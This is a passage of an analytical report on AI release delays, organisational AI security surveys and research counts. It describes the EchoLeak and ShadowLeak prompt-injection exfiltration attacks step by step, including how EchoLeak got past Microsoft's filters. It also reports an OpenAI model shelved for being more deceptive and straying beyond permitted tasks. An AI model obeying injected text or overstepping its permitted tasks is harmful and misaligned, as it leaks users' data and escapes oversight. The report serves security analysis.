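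Only about five weeks passed between the first warning and the launch. OpenAI spent part of that time strengthening its controls, and it paused many research jobs until they met the new requirements. Some Astra training and testing continued under those requirements. This may well have satisfied the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged its own compliance, and had a very popular product waiting. Outsiders cannot tell from the dates whether the engineers worked quickly or the standard was too easy to meet.

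### Models that labs held back

The best-known case of restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to give Claude Mythos Preview a general launch. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The size of that leap is disputed. The worry was that criminals would use Mythos to attack ordinary computers, so the decision doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its models' users. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

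Governments have caused delays too. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to have access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). This shows that a government can slow a release, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done alone.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer counterexample to the claim that deployment is outpacing security. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it in late September after internal tests. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal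 safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

Persistence is a selling point in an agent, so commercial pressure favoured release in this case. OpenAI still delayed release after finding a fault, despite having strong competitors. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That month the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same document, adds that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

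At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which news headlines tended to treat as one. The best known is a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

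Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, which detect attempts to misuse a model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

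The pause on general release is the most directly relevant to the claim that commercial pressure is outpacing security research. A lab found that its misuse classifiers, one of the main defences against jailbreaks, were inadequate, and it stopped launches because of that. The pretraining delay is more unusual because it slowed work on a model that was still months from having customers.

These cases show that labs sometimes delay a release, but not how often. The public learns about a delay when a company announces it or a reporter finds out, and companies have every reason to keep quiet about releasing a model with a known flaw.

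### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

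The two views are compatible. Anthropic may lose six weeks to its competitors on one model. The other number is smaller because the rest of the company's research continues while pretraining waits, so much of the progress still happens. A unilateral delay can therefore set the company back against its competitors and do little to slow the field.

Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. The effect is larger because the wait applies again to each new model. He estimates that if this rule applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates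 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

None of these figures measures security directly. Six weeks could be plenty of time for engineers to secure the computers that hold model weights, but useless for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The better test of Anthropic's delay will be what has changed by January, and whether the company extends the delay if too little has.

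### Evidence about motives

Anthropic named competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment, and OpenAI wrote the conduct of rivals into its framework. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". These statements show that competition influences policy, but not that a lab knowingly released a model with a particular unfixed flaw to beat a rival.

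Explanations of the delays also rely on inference. Anthropic announced its pause less than two weeks after its initial public offering. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds at $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an offering of this kind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on news of the delay and that criticism of Anthropic from people in AI safety had been mounting. A sceptic could see the pause as an attempt to please investors and win back critics. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably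 bring out a whistleblower.

There are similar reasons to be suspicious of OpenAI's restraint. In September, its executives were considering a joint slowdown while the company lacked the computing power to serve new subscribers, so it had less to lose by waiting. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But OpenAI had specific test results to support that decision, and the timing is weak evidence that it would have acted differently in another week.

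Anthropic's shares may have risen because investors thought a delay would prevent an expensive accident or reassure customers. If so, the market doesn't always push companies to release models quickly. But one day's share price is a poor measure of investors' views on delay, since prices move for many reasons.

Amodei has long argued that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, and he himself calls the race to the bottom "very real". Still, skilled researchers are scarce, and they can judge a lab's safety work much better than most customers.

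### Attempts to slow down together

A company that fears falling behind if it waits has a reason to want its rivals to wait too. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Support from so many competitors suggests that they would find it hard to slow down alone, although executives risk little by backing a slowdown before any rules are written.

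In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators working inside each lab with roughly an employee's access. It would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic already hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture on these terms. Lifland expects bitter disputes over each decision to block a model, but he supports giving the government that power because he trusts it more than the companies to weigh the risks of their products.

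Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested instead that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A bad measure would matter a great deal because each company would have a reason to find ways around it.

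David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable. A large lab can afford auditors, embedded evaluators and a 20% monitoring bill more easily than a new competitor can, so strict rules could protect the leading companies. But rules that benefit Anthropic might also make AI more secure. A law that applied only to the most capable models would answer part of the objection, since few small companies build them.

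The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026 it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, which makes it easier to pick a lenient one.

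## Do organisations check the security of AI before they use it?

Surveys of security leaders suggest that checking AI tools before using them went from unusual to normal in about a year. But most small businesses that use AI still have no policy on it. The most common failings in both groups involve protections that engineers already know how to build, though AI agents also have a problem that nobody has solved.

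### A rapid rise in checking

The World Economic Forum surveyed executives and other specialists in autumn 2024 for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*. It found that 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. These figures don't necessarily conflict, though the Forum called the gap a paradox. Respondents who expected AI to matter most may have been thinking of criminals or defenders using AI, and neither is a reason to test one's own chatbot.

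A year later, 64% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). That total is made up of the 40% of organisations that review their AI tools periodically and the 24% that assess them only once.

The first survey had 321 qualified respondents and the second had 804, so a rise of 27 percentage points is far too large to be chance. A change in who answered could still explain part of it. Suppose 80% of large organisations and 20% of small ones had a process in both years. The overall share would then rise from 37% to 64% only if large organisations' share of the sample rose from 28% to 73%. A shift that large seems unlikely, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

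The share of organisations without a process for checking the security of AI before using it fell from 63% to 36% in a year, which is evidence against the simplest form of the claim that deployment is outpacing security. If the respondents were typical of organisations using AI, the number using it unchecked also fell, unless the total number using AI grew by more than 75% that year. However, each organisation may have been using more AI tools or giving them wider access.

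An organisation that has a process for checking AI security may still check it poorly. The process could be a month of hostile testing or a questionnaire that the supplier fills in. One-time assessments are particularly weak, because suppliers keep changing AI products after customers have bought them.

### What official surveys find

Of the 804 respondents in the later survey, 316 were chief information security officers, a job that most businesses are too small to have. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a better guide to ordinary firms. Its researchers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent British businesses of every size, except sole traders.

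About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% said they might introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The group includes firms that hadn't started using AI and so had little risk to manage. But even if every firm with such practices had already adopted AI, only about 35% of adopters would have had them, little more than half the World Economic Forum's figure. Some of the difference may arise because DSIT asked about practices specific to AI, so a firm that puts AI through its usual software checks might have answered no.

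British businesses don't check other technology much either. Only 30% had carried out a cybersecurity risk assessment in the previous year, and 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Some of the AI adoption that looks reckless therefore reflects small firms' usual weak security. Some small firms are also cautious about AI. One told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website.

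DSIT also asked what part security plays when businesses buy software. The most common answer, from 38%, was that they buy from large or established companies and so feel protected. This is reasonable for a firm with no security staff, but it means only the supplier checks the product.

The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses, including sole traders. Only 17% of those that used AI had any policy or guidelines on it, and just 5% had a formal, written policy. (The survey's executive summary gives 17% as the share without a policy, but the detailed results contradict it.) The figures vary greatly with size:

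| Size of business | Uses AI | AI users with a formal AI policy | AI users with AI built into existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trader | 40% | 3% | 18% |
| Micro (up to 9 employees) | 41% | 8% | 27% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 51% | 17% | 31% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 58% | 22% | 31% |
| Large (250 or more) | 82% | 56% | 57% |

The first column of figures covers only businesses that handle digital data, which most do. The last column matters most for security, because an AI tool inside a company's email or finance software can access far more than a chatbot in a separate window. Among small businesses that use AI, 31% had built it into their systems but only 17% had a formal policy, so at least 14% had connected it without one. Among large businesses the two shares are almost equal, though the businesses with a policy aren't necessarily the ones that built AI into their systems.

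### Why vendors' figures lean towards alarm

Companies that sell security products also publish surveys, and their figures tend to sound worse. These companies sell more when customers are worried, and they can produce alarming figures without being dishonest because they choose whom to ask, what to ask and which answer to put in the headline. Investors in security start-ups also benefit when customers are worried.

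IBM, which sells security software, sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five of the 602 organisations in the latest study had suffered an attack on their AI models or applications. Of those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, the rules that decide which people and programs may use a system and its data. The study includes only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so the one-in-five figure does not apply to companies in general.

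The 92% also needs to be compared with the share of all organisations that lacked these controls. If that share were also 92%, the figure would not be evidence about the causes of breaches. In IBM's study, only 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. Out of every 100 organisations, then, 40 had controls and 60 did not. About 20 had an AI breach, and fewer than 2 of those 20 had controls. So about 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI breach, compared with 31% of those without.

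This large difference supports IBM's advice to control access, but it may be exaggerated. The two figures may come from differently worded questions, and people who have just dealt with a breach are likely to judge their own controls harshly.

IBM's studies also show no sign of the improvement that the World Economic Forum found. In IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025), 63% of breached organisations had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. A year later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, 68% lacked policies to oversee AI use or to manage AI that staff used without approval. The increase is small, and the survey wording may have changed. Organisations with weak security are also more likely to be breached and so included in the studies, which could hide progress elsewhere.

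Official surveys can understate security problems. DSIT warns that organisations may describe their security too favourably, and that those with the worst incidents may be less willing to take part.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much customers' own checks could achieve. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a security company, found the flaw, which they called EchoLeak. An outsider could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending one email.

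*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. Copilot could read an employee's emails and any file the employee could open. The attacker emailed the employee instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary request to a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. It would then follow the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

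Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack with a classifier to detect malicious instructions, a filter to remove links to outside sites, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The researchers found a way around all three.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but further problems appeared in May, and The Decoder reported that a full repair took five months. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings in June, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

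A customer's assessment would probably not have found EchoLeak, because finding it took specialists who could combine several weaknesses in Microsoft's defences. But a careful customer could have reduced the damage by limiting which files each employee, and therefore Copilot, could open. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents, and they write that Microsoft's fixes reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Those options make Copilot less useful, because it may miss relevant messages from clients.

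Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the method as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of the earlier cases, a similar flaw in Copilot that came to light in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed in July. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click a link.

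Willison argues that this kind of theft is possible whenever a system can access private data, receive text from attackers and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the hidden instructions.

Microsoft continues to find flaws in Copilot. It announced two more that could let the assistant disclose information, in *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, and had already fixed both. Regular repairs are a good sign because they show that somebody is looking for flaws, but they also suggest that Microsoft has been closing individual ways for information to leak without removing the underlying weakness.

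### Agents, connectors and unapproved tools

The same weakness affects products that use connectors, which link an AI system to outside services such as email or file storage. In 2025 researchers found a flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. The flaw affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent find sensitive information in the inbox and leak it by visiting a web address that included it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request to that address came from the agent's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about two months after learning of it, and there is no evidence that anyone fell victim to it.

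The World Economic Forum warned in 2026 that agents without strong governance can accumulate excessive privileges. This can happen if an agent receives access for one task and keeps it for the next. IBM's 2026 study, which covered only breached organisations, found that fewer than half were actively securing their "non-human identities", the accounts that agents and other programs use. Because of that limited sample, and because the figure covers many programs besides AI agents, it is much weaker evidence than the official surveys of AI use. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance among AI security priorities.

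Employees also use unapproved AI tools, often called shadow AI. One in five organisations in IBM's 2025 study attributed a breach to it. Only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, and 34% of those with AI governance policies regularly audited for unapproved tools. If both figures describe the same policies, about one organisation in eight did regular audits.

A process for assessing AI before deployment doesn't catch tools that employees open in a browser themselves, so the World Economic Forum's 64% overstates how much AI use organisations have checked. Larger British businesses are the most likely to have a written policy, but in June 2026 they were also much more likely than smaller ones to tell the ONS, the UK's statistics office, that they didn't know how much their staff used AI.

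Some organisations try to be careful but misunderstand the risk. A charity told DSIT's interviewers that it had chosen "closed-source AI" so that its data would stay internal. "Closed-source" means that the maker keeps the code private, which has nothing to do with where customers' data goes. The charity might have had more control over its data by running an open model on its own computers.

### What incident counts can show

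The share of organisations in IBM's studies that reported an attack on their AI rose from 13% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026. Wider use of AI could explain this rise, even if AI became no less secure. If the share of these organisations using AI had risen from 50% to 75%, for example, the rate of reported attacks among users would have stayed at about 26%. IBM's announcements don't include the share of organisations using AI.

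Official surveys give different figures for how many businesses use AI. DSIT's breaches survey found that 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, while the data survey, which counted any use, including of free tools, found that 41% of businesses handling digital data used AI. A firm where one employee uses a free chatbot might answer the two surveys differently. Because the number of users is so uncertain, nobody can calculate a reliable rate of incidents per user.

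Incident counts also miss attacks on AI systems, because victims don't always notice them and DSIT's list of attack types has no category for them. If someone had used EchoLeak against a British company, the company would probably have recorded unauthorised access to its files, or nothing if it mistook the leak for a broken image. The counts also exclude flaws that researchers find before attackers do, however serious they are.

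Other incidents are counted as AI failures although the AI had little to do with them. IBM found that AI-related breaches frequently began with vulnerable applications, badly configured cloud services or compromised APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, concludes that the problem rarely starts with the model. That may be true, but the supporting figure shows this kind of entry point at only about one in five affected companies and doesn't explain how the other breaches began.

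Incident records are more useful for finding causes than for measuring rates. A detailed account of a breach can show that an agent had access it didn't need, even if nobody knows how many other agents have the same access. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information about incidents and threats second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

### Missing research or unused knowledge?

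For most adopters, AI deployment has outpaced security practice more than security research, because they aren't applying what is already known. Restricting access, recording which tools staff use and reviewing permissions are old practices, and a firm doesn't need new research to apply them to AI. The large difference in AI breaches between organisations with and without access controls suggests that doing so would help.

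Telling organisations about the risks may not be enough to change this. Gekker and colleagues say that adoption of existing solutions lags partly because of cost, organisational capacity and the difficulty of integrating fixes. A manager at a medium-sized British retail or wholesale business told DSIT that its new customer-management software didn't support multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. The manager had pointed this out while the company was introducing the software, but the company adopted it anyway.

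Agents are harder to secure, as EchoLeak showed. An organisation can protect an email assistant from this attack by not letting it read messages from strangers, but reading those messages is much of the assistant's job. Until researchers solve prompt injection, organisations will have to give up some of an agent's usefulness to make it secure.

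## How much research goes to security, and does it match what experts ask for?

Only about 1% of papers at the leading AI conferences are about attacking or protecting AI models, though their number is rising fast. That figure leaves out the conferences where many security specialists publish, and most of the work companies do in private. It is also a poor guide to whether researchers are doing what experts ask for, because many of the experts' top priorities would never become papers.

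### Counting conference papers

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by the leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, and general capabilities.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | All other papers |
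|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,692 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,643 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,518 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 11,505 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 10,980 |

A third of these safety papers cover the topics closest to AI security: adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to altered inputs (298 papers); red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286); and safeguards such as filters (199). These 783 papers make up only 1.4% of everything the conferences accepted. Almost half of the safety papers concern either interpretability, the study of how models work inside, or alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people intend.

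Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers rose by 643, while the number of other papers rose by 4,987. Safety's share quadrupled, but the gap between the yearly totals also widened. The share is the better measure here, because the gap widens whenever fewer than half of the additional papers are on safety, and few people want a share that high. About one in nine of the additional papers was on safety, almost twice safety's average share in 2025.

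Some of the other papers study fairness or reliability, and many are theoretical and may never make a model more powerful, so they are not all capability research.

Researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations have written most of the new safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers counted had a link to a safety organisation or funder on a list drawn up for the count. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, although the list probably misses some links. So the growth doesn't seem to depend on a handful of donors.

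### What changes with the definition

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found similar growth at ten conferences, including the same three and others on language and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Over the six years, 673 of the 69,290 papers in the study (1.0%) were on red-teaming, adversarial robustness or safeguards.

The two counts are less independent than they look, because both relied on language models from the same developer, DeepSeek. Silva and Oduro repeated parts of their analysis with a model from a different family. The models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as possible safety or ethics papers, and for 85% on whether that concern was central enough to count. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements about centrality and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

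Definitions affect the count more than these errors do. Silva and Oduro define safety as work on highly capable systems, so they class research on the robustness of narrow image classifiers as reliability. This leaves out much of the work on adversarial examples, which for years was most of AI security. They also class nearly all privacy research as ethics, although some of it protects training data from attackers. If all 949 privacy papers counted as security, the total would rise from 673 to 1,622, or 2.3% of the papers. That would be too high, since not every privacy paper involves an attacker, but 1.0% is too low.

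Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety.

The mix of safety research has changed too. According to Silva and Oduro, the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. This increase overstates any move towards security because the category labels are misleading. Every paper under "capability control" is about alignment training. Almost half of those under "threat modelling" are about safeguards, and most of the rest are evaluations. The 2020 share also represents only six of 34 papers.

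Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to test whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions classify most work on bias as ethics, so part of this result is unsurprising. Their most useful finding for security is that 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, but only 0.8% (about 17 papers in six years) drew on deployed systems and 0.4% (about 9 papers) on audits.

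### Companies, universities and deployment data

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading AI companies with six American universities. These institutions produced 9,439 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias, hallucination (when a model makes things up) and policy.

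Safety and reliability made up about 15% of the companies' papers and 11.5% of the universities'. (Dividing the safety row of the study's table by the other row gives 18% and 13%, which are too high because the other row excludes safety papers.) When Strauss and colleagues credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, the figures were 16% and 12%. Companies published proportionally more safety work than universities, which fits poorly with the idea that commercial pressure simply crowds it out. But companies may be more willing to publish safety research than research that would help their rivals.

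The companies mostly published on alignment and testing models before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Research on the safety of agents was also scarce. Just four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, which companies rely on to block misuse.

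These low figures have weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words. For medicine, for example, they used "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so they would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and doctors. Most of the areas they chose involve ordinary failures rather than attacks. Their data end in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents.

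Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its own product causes harm. That may be true, but universities have no product to protect, and their share was only slightly higher. A lack of data could better explain the universities' low figures. Companies can see how people use their models and where those models fail, whereas outsiders have to rely on reported incidents and a few public collections of chat logs.

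Strauss and colleagues propose disclosure rules similar to those for reporting trades in financial markets. Companies running high-risk applications would provide three kinds of data: privacy-protected logs of events, records of how the system carried out its operations, and details of each model's version, training methods and known limitations. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. The law would protect companies that share data and researchers who investigate it from some legal claims. The problem Strauss and colleagues describe is real, though they work for the AI Disclosures Project and could be expected to favor disclosure.

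For security research, the hardest part would be protecting privacy without hiding attacks. The event logs would use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether one person's record is in the data. This works well for common patterns, but a successful prompt injection might affect a single customer, and the noise that protects that customer would also hide the attack. So security researchers would probably need the deeper access that the proposal reserves for auditors. Detailed logs would also become a target for thieves.

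### What labs publish and whom they employ

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of safety research at three labs. Finke had a language model judge, from their titles, which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. OpenAI's share appeared to be rising, Google DeepMind's was lower but rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling.

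The fall at Anthropic may not be real, because the count missed a separate alignment blog where the company publishes much of its safety research. The comparison with Google DeepMind is also unfair, since DeepMind publishes many scientific papers unrelated to its main language models. Finke himself warned that the count weights every publication equally, though a blog post and a paper can represent very different amounts of work.

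A bigger problem with any count of published research is that labs often publish safety work but rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. The published share therefore probably overstates how much of a lab's effort goes to safety.

Staff counts avoid that problem but have others. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing at leading AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of her column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary adds that the count has no clear definition of safety work and combines about 200 people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI.

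The 3.4% is a share of all employees, including those who sell products or manage offices. If only a third of the 11,000 did research, the same 373 people would be about 10% of the researchers. The estimate may also miss engineers who work on safety part of the time, and it is unclear whether it includes the staff who protect the company's computers and model weights.

The research group Epoch AI found that recent growth in job postings at AI labs was particularly concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Although postings don't measure current staffing, they are better evidence of commercial priorities than the 3.4% because they show where companies want to grow. This hiring could also lower the safety share of staff even if no lab moves anyone out of safety.

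### What the counts leave out

Neither large count includes security conferences. Computer security specialists often publish at these conferences, such as USENIX Security, so the totals would miss a paper there on stealing or poisoning models. The counts also exclude workshops, journals, company reports and papers that no conference accepted. Some of the most practical security work appears in those places.

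Paper counts omit even more of the work on the other side of the comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of 2025's 95 notable AI models to industry and only one to academia. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. Much of the work that went into these models will never appear in a conference paper. A count of papers can therefore show how academics divide their attention, but not how the whole field divides its effort.

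The world's capacity for AI computing grew about 3.3-fold a year after 2022, according to Stanford HAI, or roughly 36-fold in three years. Over the same period, the yearly number of safety papers at the three leading conferences grew about 15-fold. Papers and computing power can't be compared directly, but safety's share of papers could rise while its share of computing power fell. None of these figures measures how much computing power goes to security.

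Funding is equally hard to trace. Among the safety papers at those three conferences, 120 acknowledged support from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, twelve times as many as acknowledged the next philanthropic funder. These acknowledgements show who supports published research but not how much they give, since each could refer to a small travel grant or several years of salaries.

Paper counts also don't measure influence. The companies that Strauss and colleagues studied produced fewer than half as many papers as the universities, after adjusting for authorship, but those papers received about 50% more citations. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, since researchers cite work on widely used products. But if a few company papers set the topics for thousands of others,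 paper counts are a poor measure of who decides what researchers study.

### How one panel chose its priorities

Gekker and colleagues asked experts which projects would do most for AI security, and the experts' answers offer one standard for judging the direction of research. They interviewed five people, listed 60 possible projects, and brought together 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) to add to the list and rate each project's importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers looked for existing work on each one.

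The panel scored importance from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues then converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the scoring guide, in which the steps between scores were far from equal. The conversion gives great weight to each 5. With 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by more than six points, and only about 12 points separate the first project from the tenth.

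It also affected the order. The top project, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, averaged 46.89. A framework for controlling agents' permissions came third with 46.00. The published averages and spreads make it possible to work out the original votes:

| Project | Scores of 5 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 3 | Scores of 2 | Simple average | Converted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
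| Deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Agent permissions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.25 | 46.00 |

A simple average would have ranked agent permissions above deterrence. The conversion is defensible if a 5 means ten times as much as a 4, but the exact ranks deserve little confidence. The panel is better evidence that experienced people think all of these projects matter.

Gekker and colleagues also ranked projects by cost-effectiveness, which they calculated like this:

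cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that everyone working on a project contributes equally, so a newcomer to a field with nine existing efforts gets credit for a tenth of the benefit. This favours cheap projects that few people have started. A public hub of AI security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, although its importance score was only 8.75. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect models and data during processing, scored 42.73 for importance but came close to the bottom for cost-effectiveness. The second ranking therefore shows where a newcomer could do some good cheaply, but it would be a bad guide to how a government or a large company should divide its whole budget.

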